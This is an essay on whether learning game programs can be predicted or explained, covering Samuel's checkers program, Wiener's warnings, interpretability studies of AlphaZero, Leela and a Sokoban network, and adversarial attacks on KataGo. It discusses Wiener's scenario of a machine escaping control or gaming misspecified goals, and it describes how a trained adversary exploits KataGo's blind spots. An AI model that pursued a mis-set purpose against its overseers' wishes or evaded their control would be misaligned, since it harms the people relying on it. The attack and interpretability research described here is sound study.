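In Samuel's actual program, the order of results matters even if no term leaves the formula. The program moves a term's correlation 1/N of the way towards +1 when the term's contribution has the same sign as delta, and 1/N of the way towards −1 when the signs differ. For a new term, N is 16. If a new term agrees with delta once and then disagrees once, its correlation goes from 0 to 0.0625 and then to 0.0625 − 1.0625/16, or about −0.004. If the disagreement comes first, the correlation ends at about +0.004. Since the sign of the correlation becomes the sign of the term, the program can count the same feature as good or bad depending on the order of the same two results.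 The effect is tiny at this stage, but Samuel wanted recent experience to outweigh old experience, and he capped N at 256 so that it always would.

Samuel seems to have worried about this himself. He included a term called Recapture that was identical to another called Exchange, to test the effect of the haphazard times at which terms entered and left. He did not report a result, but after 42 games Exchange was on his list of discarded terms and Recapture was not.

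In the simplified example, someone gives the program the same four games in a different order. A program in real play uses its formula to choose its moves, so an early difference in the formula also changes which games it plays afterwards.

### What could be written down

Samuel could print the formula at any moment. To know how the program would go on learning, he would also need its correlations, the marks against each term, the order of the queue and Beta's formula. These take up little room. Learning by generalisation used 650 of the program's roughly 6,800 instructions, plus 500 words of the computer's memory as working space. At 36 binary digits to the word, the working space held the equivalent of about 5,400 decimal digits, which would fill fewer than four of Turing's sheets of paper. The 53,000 positions saved by rote would take about 1,450 sheets, which is inconvenient but possible.

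Predicting the formula after the next hundred games is harder. A game in the first series averaged 68 moves, and about 20 of them changed the formula, so a hundred games would bring roughly 2,000 changes. Each change depends on the position on the board and on the formula as the previous change left it. Samuel offered no shortcut, and the obvious method is to play the games. At his usual limit of 30 seconds a move, that would take his computer about 57 hours.

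A forecast is sometimes still possible. When Alpha plays Beta, both players are inside the program, and Samuel described no random element in their choice of moves. A faster computer with the same code and starting state should therefore reach the same formula first, and its result would serve as a forecast. This method fails against a human opponent, because half of the moves are unknown until the opponent makes them.

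Samuel could make rougher forecasts without knowing which terms would be in the formula. He expected Alpha to win a smaller share of its games over time, because improvement becomes harder as a player gets better, and he saw some evidence of this in the play.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* the following May, he used the checkers program as evidence that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He argued that programs like Samuel's show originality in their tactics and even in how they weight their strategy.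 The article's subtitle was a warning about unforeseen strategies developing "at rates that baffle their programmers".

Wiener was concerned about how long it takes to understand what such machines do. He allowed that we may, in principle, be able to understand any machine we can build. But if a machine works much faster than we do, we may understand what it did only after it has finished. The power to stop it is useless if we do not know in time that we need to. A driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

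Wiener wrote that such programs "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. That seems too strong for Samuel's checkers program, which took half a minute per move and printed each one. Samuel could stop the learning and restore an earlier formula by hand if he disliked the new one, but he did not know in advance what formula the learning would produce.

Wiener later put the point more carefully. In one sense, Wiener conceded in *God and Golem, Inc*, the designer has built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But the designer need not have foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty in defeating his own program, whereas for a time it beat him rather consistently. (Samuel was no expert at checkers, and with some instruction and practice he began to win again.)

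This inference is reasonable but is little help in understanding learning. A player who could forecast every reply could look for a winning line of play, and Samuel's later victories suggest that such lines existed. But a program with a fixed formula and a deep enough search might also beat its author. In both cases, as with Turing's surprises, the author has not worked out all the consequences of the rules. Learning makes those consequences harder to work out, because the rules for choosing moves come to depend on games that nobody has played yet.

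### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it has no will. In the same sentence, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he added that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". He made an exception for the occasional malfunction. According to the longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

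"Put in" can mean at least two things, so Wiener and Samuel may not contradict each other, even though one asserts the sentence that the other rejects. Wiener was mainly interested in whether the programmer could foresee the strategy, and Samuel was interested in where the machine's goals came from.

Samuel's own experiments support Wiener on foresight. Samuel wrote in 1959 that he gave the program a list of features whose correct signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". He supplied the procedure for setting the weights, but their final values came from the games. The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is therefore false of his program if it means that the programmer supplied the strategy. It is true only if the games count among the things put in, and then it no longer implies that the programmer knew what would come out.

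Samuel's argument is stronger on goals. The program pursued piece advantage because he had programmed it to, and it could not learn to do otherwise. It came to favour mobility combined with control of the centre because, under his rules, this combination helped to predict later scores, and piece advantage anchored those scores. This fits his phrase about subsidiary intentions quite well, since a subsidiary goal can derive from the programmer's goal even if nobody foresaw it.

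Wiener had largely accepted this already. He advised making sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire", which assumes that the purpose comes from us. He imagined a learning machine that controls weapons and trains on war games. If the rules for victory in the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. It could do this without a will of its own, just by being good at the task someone had set it. Samuel's remark about the genie misses this point, because the fables Wiener cited are mostly about magic that grants exactly what people ask for.

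The programming error in Samuel's second series raises a similar difficulty, because a programmer can write an instruction that doesn't express what the programmer wants. The machine executed the code as written, so it did not malfunction, but Samuel never intended the code to stop Beta from adopting Alpha's formula.

Samuel and Wiener directly disagree on one point. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave has wishes that the master did not supply. If machines have no such wishes, as Samuel held, the comparison fails, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program had any.

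Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener held that the dangers of machines came from our own stupidities and shortcomings, not from "an independent will". Samuel thought that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. But Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes is consistent with his 1952 view and does not depend on the comparison of machines with slaves.

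The predictability objection should be kept separate from Samuel's argument that his program's goals came from him. He could have been right about that even if he had been completely unable to predict the program, and a creature could be entirely predictable yet have goals that nobody gave it. People still argue that a machine is not an agent because of where its goals came from, and the claim that machines are predictable does not strengthen that argument.

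### Finding the program's limits

Samuel kept working on checkers and later replaced the weighted sum with what he called signature tables. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes these as much better, though the program still could not outplay checkers masters. But *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), a draft epilogue from his computer files, reports that learning by generalisation soon reached a plateau because of limitations that became apparent only slowly. It adds that the signature tables looked promising until players well below master strength discovered certain weaknesses and learned to lead the program into positions it played very badly.

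These players presumably knew nothing of the tables, yet they had found a regularity in the program's behaviour that its author had missed, although he had every number in it. So a complete description does not guarantee even the best rough forecasts. Someone trying to beat a program by playing against it may notice things that a person reading its coefficients would not think to look for.

### Programs that nobody specified exactly

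Samuel's reply assumes that the programmer's intentions are clear enough for the machine's intentions to derive from them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, attacked this view of programming in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967). He thought that the popular belief that computers can do only what people program them to do confuses form with content. A programmer has to follow the computer's grammar exactly, but can use it to express ideas as vague as any others. Minsky called it a superstition that we cannot write a program without an extremely clear and precise idea of what it should do and how.

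Samuel wrote precise definitions of 38 terms for his checkers program without knowing which of them mattered, or even whether some were good or bad. He left out certain concepts that expert players appeared to use because he could not define them, and relied instead on a surplus of rough substitutes.

Minsky also described how a program can be patched so many times that the people who wrote every line can no longer say with confidence what it will do. This can happen without any learning, if each person who edits the program understands only part of the existing code.

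That weakens the contrast between an ordinary program, which its author understands, and a learning program, which its author stops understanding. It is also a problem for Samuel's account of intentions, because if a dozen people have patched a program for different reasons, its behaviour may not derive from any single set of intentions. Samuel could correctly answer that all the intentions are still human, but "the programmer intended it" would then explain much less about any particular thing the program does.

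A patched program still has a definite P and U, but its programmers can no longer explain it, so they cannot make the quick forecasts that an explanation would allow.

### Inductive leaps

People often predict each other without knowing anything about the brain. If a hungry friend knows there is lasagne in the refrigerator, we expect the friend to open it. In 1981 the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed describing programs in the same way, by their knowledge and goals, on the assumption that a program will choose actions it knows will lead to its goals. He called this the knowledge level. In 1986 Thomas Dietterich asked which learning programs can be predicted at this level and found that an important class of them cannot.

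In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a rewritten version of the 1986 paper, Dietterich treats everything a program could work out with unlimited computing time before acting as part of its knowledge. By this test, some learning adds no knowledge. For example, one program began with a correct but slow method for deciding whether it is safe to stack one object on another, and learned a faster one. With unlimited time, it would have given the same answers before it learned the faster method.

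A simple database does acquire knowledge. If it holds the rule that all men are mortal, and someone adds the fact that Homer is a man, it can now answer whether Homer is mortal. But anyone who knows the database's original contents and the added fact can deduce the same answer.

Dietterich's third case was ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that learns to classify objects from examples. Suppose ID3's first example is a small red square labelled "pretty". ID3 then classifies everything as pretty. If the second example is a large black square labelled "ugly", ID3 switches to the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. A rule that small things are pretty and large things are ugly would fit both examples equally well, and Dietterich called the choice of colour arbitrary. A large red circle would be pretty under the colour rule but ugly under the size rule, and neither the examples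 nor the goal of classifying objects correctly determines which answer ID3 will give.

Dietterich described ID3 as making an "inductive leap" beyond what it knows. Critics had complained that such leaps are unjustified, and they are in the sense that the evidence does not prove the conclusion. Dietterich thought the complaint misguided because a program trying to learn something new cannot already have the right answer. Any program that generalises from a few examples has to prefer some conclusions to others that fit the examples equally well.

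This unpredictability exists only at the knowledge level. Dietterich pointed out that we can predict ID3 from its internal workings. It represents its rules as a decision tree, a branching series of tests, and is biased towards the smallest tree that fits the examples. In this case a tree that tests size is as small as one that tests colour, so we would also need to know how the code breaks ties to predict the result with certainty. His result therefore counts against the hope of predicting a learning program from its purpose and training alone, but it does not refute the second premise of the predictability objection for anyone who has the code.

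By this test, all of the learning in Samuel's program counts as a gain in speed, because with unlimited time and memory the program could follow every line to the end of the game and would need neither its saved positions nor its formula. Dietterich reached the same conclusion about LEX, a program that learned which methods to try first when solving calculus problems. But he added that the part of LEX that stores the hints, taken by itself, does acquire knowledge. The same is true of the part of Samuel's program that holds the formula. Before any games, it contains no information about which of its 16 terms to favor, and after a few dozen it strongly favors some of them.

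Those preferences are inductive leaps, and Samuel found that the program went too far when new terms came to dominate the formula on insufficient evidence. To work out which terms the program would favour, someone would have needed to know the 650 instructions by which it learned, as well as its goal of winning and the record of every game.

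## AlphaZero and other game networks: every weight known, the play partly explained

Samuel had to write the terms of his program's formula himself. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It learned each game by playing against itself, and it beat a champion program in all three. Its designers can read every one of the millions of numbers that store what it learned, but explaining what those numbers do is much harder. Researchers have worked on this for several years, mostly with chess networks and a smaller network that solves box-pushing puzzles.

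### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually sets negative totals to zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The network in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) takes the current position and the seven before it. It returns a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at the best one. It also estimates the result as a number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

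The search improves on this first guess by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the line. After 800 simulations, the search counts how many times it tried each move from the current position. These counts are usually a better guide than the first guess because they reflect what may happen several moves later.

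During training, AlphaZero plays both sides and chooses moves in proportion to the counts. The update rule then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the network's error, which for each position is

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to it and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The last term is a small penalty for large weights, where θ is the set of all the weights.

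Suppose only two moves are worth considering. The network gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, but the search runs 200 of its 800 simulations on the first and 600 on the second. The middle part of the error is then about 1.11. It would fall to 0.56 if the network had given 25% and 75%, so the update moves the probabilities in that direction. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part adds 0.64 to the error, and the update raises the prediction too. The next search starts from a better first guess and so produces better targets for the next update.

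Unlike the terms in Samuel's formula, the features in AlphaZero's network come from training. Its chess training consisted of 44 million games and 700,000 updates, and ran for nine hours on about 5,000 specialised processors. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

Silver and colleagues used the same procedure for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Knowing the procedure is therefore not enough to know what any particular network can do.

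AlphaZero's weights stayed fixed during the match, and it always played the move that its search had tried most often. A description of it would therefore have stayed accurate, unlike a description of Samuel's formula, which went out of date every few moves. The code and weights provide a conditional description of the trained player, but the description must also include the computer's speed. AlphaZero had a minute for each move and searched about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million a move. A slower computer would search fewer positions in that time and might choose a different move.

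### A short program and its product

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports layer sizes that imply about 23 million weights. At 32 binary digits each, the weights would fill about 150,000 of Turing's sheets of paper. The network applies most of them once for each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes about 1.5 billion multiplications. A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need more than 40 years.

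The training code is short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that a few screens of code are enough for one that learns Go. Lillicrap had helped to build AlphaZero. They teach this code to students, who come to really understand it. The two researchers also have every weight of the trained network and can compute anything about how it operates, so in one sense they have a complete description. Yet they knew of nobody who felt able to say how such a network chooses one Go move over another.

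The neuroscience paper *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already raised the question of what it would mean to understand an artificial network when we know all its connections, its learning rule and all its training data.

Lillicrap and Kording's answer depends on how far good play can be compressed into rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a similarly compact way to evaluate a Go position, despite centuries of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording argued that good play at Go needs a very large number of rules, and that the rules are "heavy tailed", meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them still has much to gain from the rest.

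How much of a game a short list of rules can explain depends on how quickly the rules become less useful. Suppose that each rule is half as useful as the one before. The first ten rules then provide 99.9% of the benefit, and a book that lists them explains nearly everything. Suppose instead that there are a million rules, and that the second is half as useful as the first, the third is a third as useful as the first, and so on. The first ten then provide only about 20% of the benefit, and the first thousand about 52%. A short book about this game could be correct and still leave out most of what a strong player knows.

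They also argued that much of what a trained network stores comes from the world and is as complicated as the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no neat principle implies these facts. This part of the argument fits AlphaZero less well. AlphaZero trained on no human games, so everything its network stores about chess came from the rules, the code and the random numbers used in training. In principle, the weights have a short, exact description, which is to run this program with these random numbers. (A real replay would probably also need a record of the order in which thousands of processors delivered their games.) But anyone using this description would have to play the 44 million games again, and it explains almost nothing about any particular move.

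The code is also not enough without the random numbers. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting weights and looked at the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening in which Black has two main replies. The trained networks gave the two replies these probabilities.

| Black's reply | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
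| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

McGrath and colleagues saw no major theoretical difference between the first two replies, so the merits of the moves do not explain why one network strongly favours the knight and another the pawn. The choice seems arbitrary, as ID3's choice between colour and size was. A person who understood the learning procedure perfectly could predict that the network would learn a sensible reply, but not which one.

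### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network had come to represent any of the ideas that people use to discuss chess. When the network evaluates a position, each layer produces 16,384 intermediate numbers called activations. The team used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property of the position from a layer's activations, such as how freely White's pieces can move. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes for continuous-valued concepts on 30,000 others. If a probe does well, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

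They probed for the concepts in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation formula and for 116 more of their own. One measure of success was r², which is 1 if a probe predicts a concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was above 0.75 from about the tenth layer of a well-trained network. The probes also detected fairly accurately whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. They had almost no success with a few concepts, many of them about pawns.

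When the probe's score erred most in White's favour compared with Stockfish's, White could always take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search will find the capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it.

An r² of 0.75 shows how well AlphaZero's activations predict a human concept. It does not directly measure how much the network's choice of move depends on that concept, so it does not mean that three-quarters of AlphaZero's play has been explained. McGrath and colleagues noted that probing finds correlations, not causes, and called their results far from a complete understanding of the system.

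They had more success in describing how the play changed during training. The probes and related tests indicated that the network learned the value of the pieces first, and that king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at games between successive versions of AlphaZero without having seen these results. He thought that the version after 16,000 updates valued pieces only crudely, that the version after 32,000 valued them soundly, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. This explanation of the learning is short enough for a chess player to use, but it isn't detailed enough to predict the next move.

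This kind of probing can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players might lack. They used earlier versions of the network to help pick out complex positions, and extracted candidate concepts without naming them in advance. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program and a statistical comparison with human games indicated that it was new. They then had four top grandmasters study example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

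Teaching is a good test of whether a concept is real, because a pupil cannot benefit from a pattern the researcher only imagined. But it doesn't show how many concepts remain to be found, or how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from those already found.

### Looking ahead without a search

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the network's move changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero whose network anyone can download. They turned off the engine's search and used only the network's first choice of move, which is enough to play strongly. The network has about 109 million weights in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so researchers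 can examine what it stores about a particular square.

They wanted to know whether the network considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until two moves later.

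The team changed each puzzle slightly by adding, removing or moving a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed greatly but a weaker network was little affected. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed version. When they did this at the tenth layer for the square of the third move (h4 in the example), the correct move lost enough support, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations for the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

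They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of that type, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results make a strong case that the network looks ahead in some positions. But the team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only about 22,500 that Leela could solve and the weaker network could not. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, or give a precise account of how it does so.

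Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found signs that the network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, again counting each side's moves separately. It also processes more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one winning line, the network often switched to another.

However, the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The component found by Jenner and colleagues matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as it does in the knight example. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single component of that kind has much effect. Cruz's results describe the network more fully, but they also make the explanation longer, since each type of position may need its own account.

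Predicting the network's move from its look-ahead mechanism can go badly wrong, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the final stage of Leela's network to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they called "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. Using much the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

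The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. The same squares mattered, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of the result was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The network seems to fail because its last layers increasingly favour safe play, while the correct move is usually a sacrifice.

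To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change produced 519 new correct answers and 129 new mistakes. A bias towards safety is therefore probably a main cause, but more than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles remained unsolved, and the team did not work out how the weights produce the bias.

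Someone who predicted the network's moves on the forgotten puzzles from its training objective would have been wrong, as would someone who predicted them from the look-ahead mechanism. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, and on average it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the update rule would therefore have pushed the network towards that move. Running the network gives the right prediction every time and requires no understanding of how it works.

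### A plan for pushing boxes

The most thorough explanation so far is of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push against a wall may make a level impossible. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries activations from one move to the next, so it has a memory that changes during play even though its weights are fixed.

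An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the network's activations contain a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then described where the network stores its plan and how it makes one. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right when it reaches that square.

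The weights build the plan from both ends. Some mark the first squares of a path next to each box and each target, and others extend these paths one square at a time, with a bias toward straight lines. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If there are two routes for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

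The team could check this account's predictions. If the "box right" channel controls pushes to the right, changing it should change what the network does.

| Channels changed | How often the network took the intended alternative action |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Future movements of boxes | 86.3% |
| Future movements of the player | 53.2% |

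The last figure is low partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the team didn't limit the test to those moments.

More surprisingly, the account implies that the network normally takes the shorter of two paths only because it completes that path sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues planted two partly finished paths in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer path and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter.

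The account also helped them repair a failure. The network had trained on 10 by 10 grids, and it failed on a certain zigzag level when the grid was larger than 15 by 15, because the numbers that represent a path shrink as the path gets longer. When the team multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved the level at sizes up to 25 by 25. An explanation that only fits past behaviour is rarely enough to work out which numbers to change. The team also found the same basic mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts, so this part of the explanation, unlike AlphaZero's opening preferences, does not depend on chance in training.

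The team found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain when the network leaves one box half-way and starts on another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the plan. They describe their work as only a partial reverse-engineering, although they believe it is the most detailed account of any network of this complexity.

### Replacing a part with its explanation

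To test whether an explanation of part of a network leaves something out, researchers often replace that part with something simpler that does only what the explanation says the part does. They then measure how much worse the network performs.

Suppose a network solves 90% of its puzzles. With one part disabled it solves 40%, and with a simple replacement for that part it solves 80%. Disabling the part lowers the score by 50 percentage points and the replacement recovers 40 of them, so the explanation captures 80% of what the part contributes to solving these puzzles and misses the other 20%.

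Taufeeque and colleagues report several tests of this kind on the Sokoban network. One concerns the final stage, which turns the plan into an action and has about 800,000 weights. A simple formula with 135 numbers can stand in for it, and chooses the same action 77.9% of the time. That is an impressive compression, but the errors add up. If they were independent, the formula would match the network for ten moves in a row only about 8% of the time. (A different move need not be a bad one, so the formula may solve more levels than this suggests.)

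The researchers also tested a part of the memory that their account mostly ignores. When they replaced its contents with an average value, so that it could no longer carry information about the level, performance fell by about 21%. The simplified account is therefore good enough for most levels but not all.

They also tested the division of the channels into those that hold the plan and those that don't. When they erased what the 59 planning channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. When they did the same to the other 37 channels, it fell by 10.5%. If only the planning channels carried information the network needed from one step to the next, the second figure should have been close to zero. To check that the difference was not just due to the larger number of planning channels, they repeated the test with 37 planning channels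 chosen at random, and the share fell by 41.3%.

Causal scrubbing, a stricter procedure that Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022, also tests whether the details an explanation leaves out are irrelevant. If an explanation implies that part of a network responds only to the position of the nearest box, researchers should be able to replace that part's activations with those from any other level where the nearest box is in the same place, without lowering performance. If performance drops, the part was also responding to something else.

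These tests usually measure average performance on a chosen set of positions, so an explanation can do well on them while missing something rare and important. The forgotten puzzles would hardly show up in a test on ordinary games, and some Go programs with excellent records had a serious weakness that ordinary opponents had not exposed.

An exact copy of the part would pass every test but wouldn't be an explanation, so we need to know how short the replacement is as well as how well it works. The interesting explanations lie between the full list of weights, which is perfectly faithful but far too long to follow, and "it tries to win", which anyone can follow but which predicts few moves.

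### Is a short and faithful account possible?

Some people will see the gaps in these explanations as unfinished work. Researchers have complete access to the networks and can repeat any experiment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In four years they went from finding correlations in AlphaZero to an account of the Sokoban network that let them predict strange behaviour and repair a failure. Despite their doubts, Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might eventually find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. As a demanding test, they suggested using it to write a powerful Go network directly instead of training one.

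There is also some evidence that training can find compact solutions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then suddenly learns to handle new ones. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall as this happens, as if it had replaced a long list of cases with a rule. If networks do this often, they may have more short explanations than their size suggests.

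But a network can learn a compact solution only if the task has one. Sokoban is hard to play well, yet the method of extending paths from both ends is easy to state and works on almost any level. Chess may have no such method. Cruz found different mechanisms for different types of position, and Sandmann and colleagues found that another tendency in the network can override a mechanism that is working properly. A full account would have to specify when each mechanism operates and which prevails, and it might end up almost as long as the list of weights. We would expect this if the knowledge needed for chess has the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording attributed to Go.

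They thought it might be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task in any meaningful way, and suggested looking for a proof. The failures so far don't prove this, because the next research team could always find a better set of concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as still lacking an agreed framework, so it is unclear whether everyone is looking for the same kind of explanation.

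The successes don't settle the matter either, because researchers begin with the parts that are easiest to explain. Early progress will be quick even if the tail is heavy and later progress is very slow, so the work to date would look much the same in either case. A better test would be to substitute the explanation for the network and measure how much each added page improves the results. If the improvement stays large as the explanation grows, completing it is mainly a matter of effort. If the improvement dwindles while much of the play is still unexplained, a short and faithful account probably does not exist.

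Lillicrap and Kording also mentioned the possibility that humans will never understand such a network but a more capable AI will. That AI might be able to teach us part of what it had learned, much as Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's games to teach grandmasters. But if its full account were too long for any person to follow, it would be no more useful to us as an explanation than the weights are.

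## Go programs whose record of wins hid a weakness

People who use a strong game program usually describe it by its results and seldom try to explain its weights. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, and its results supported the short description "superhuman at Go". It beat ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Even without search, KataGo played about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe.

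In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting. The same opponent loses to human amateurs.

### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo rather than against itself, and it learned only from its own moves in those games. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to the network and get the output, but it had no access to the weights. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

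A Go game ends when both players pass. The first successful adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness.

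The table gives the second adversary's results. A "visit" is roughly one simulation in KataGo's search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helps it against the adversary, but KataGo still lost most of their games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer.

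These results do not fit on a single scale of playing strength. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo.

### Rings of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are safe without playing the position out.

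The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures it. A human player would normally see the danger and defend, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

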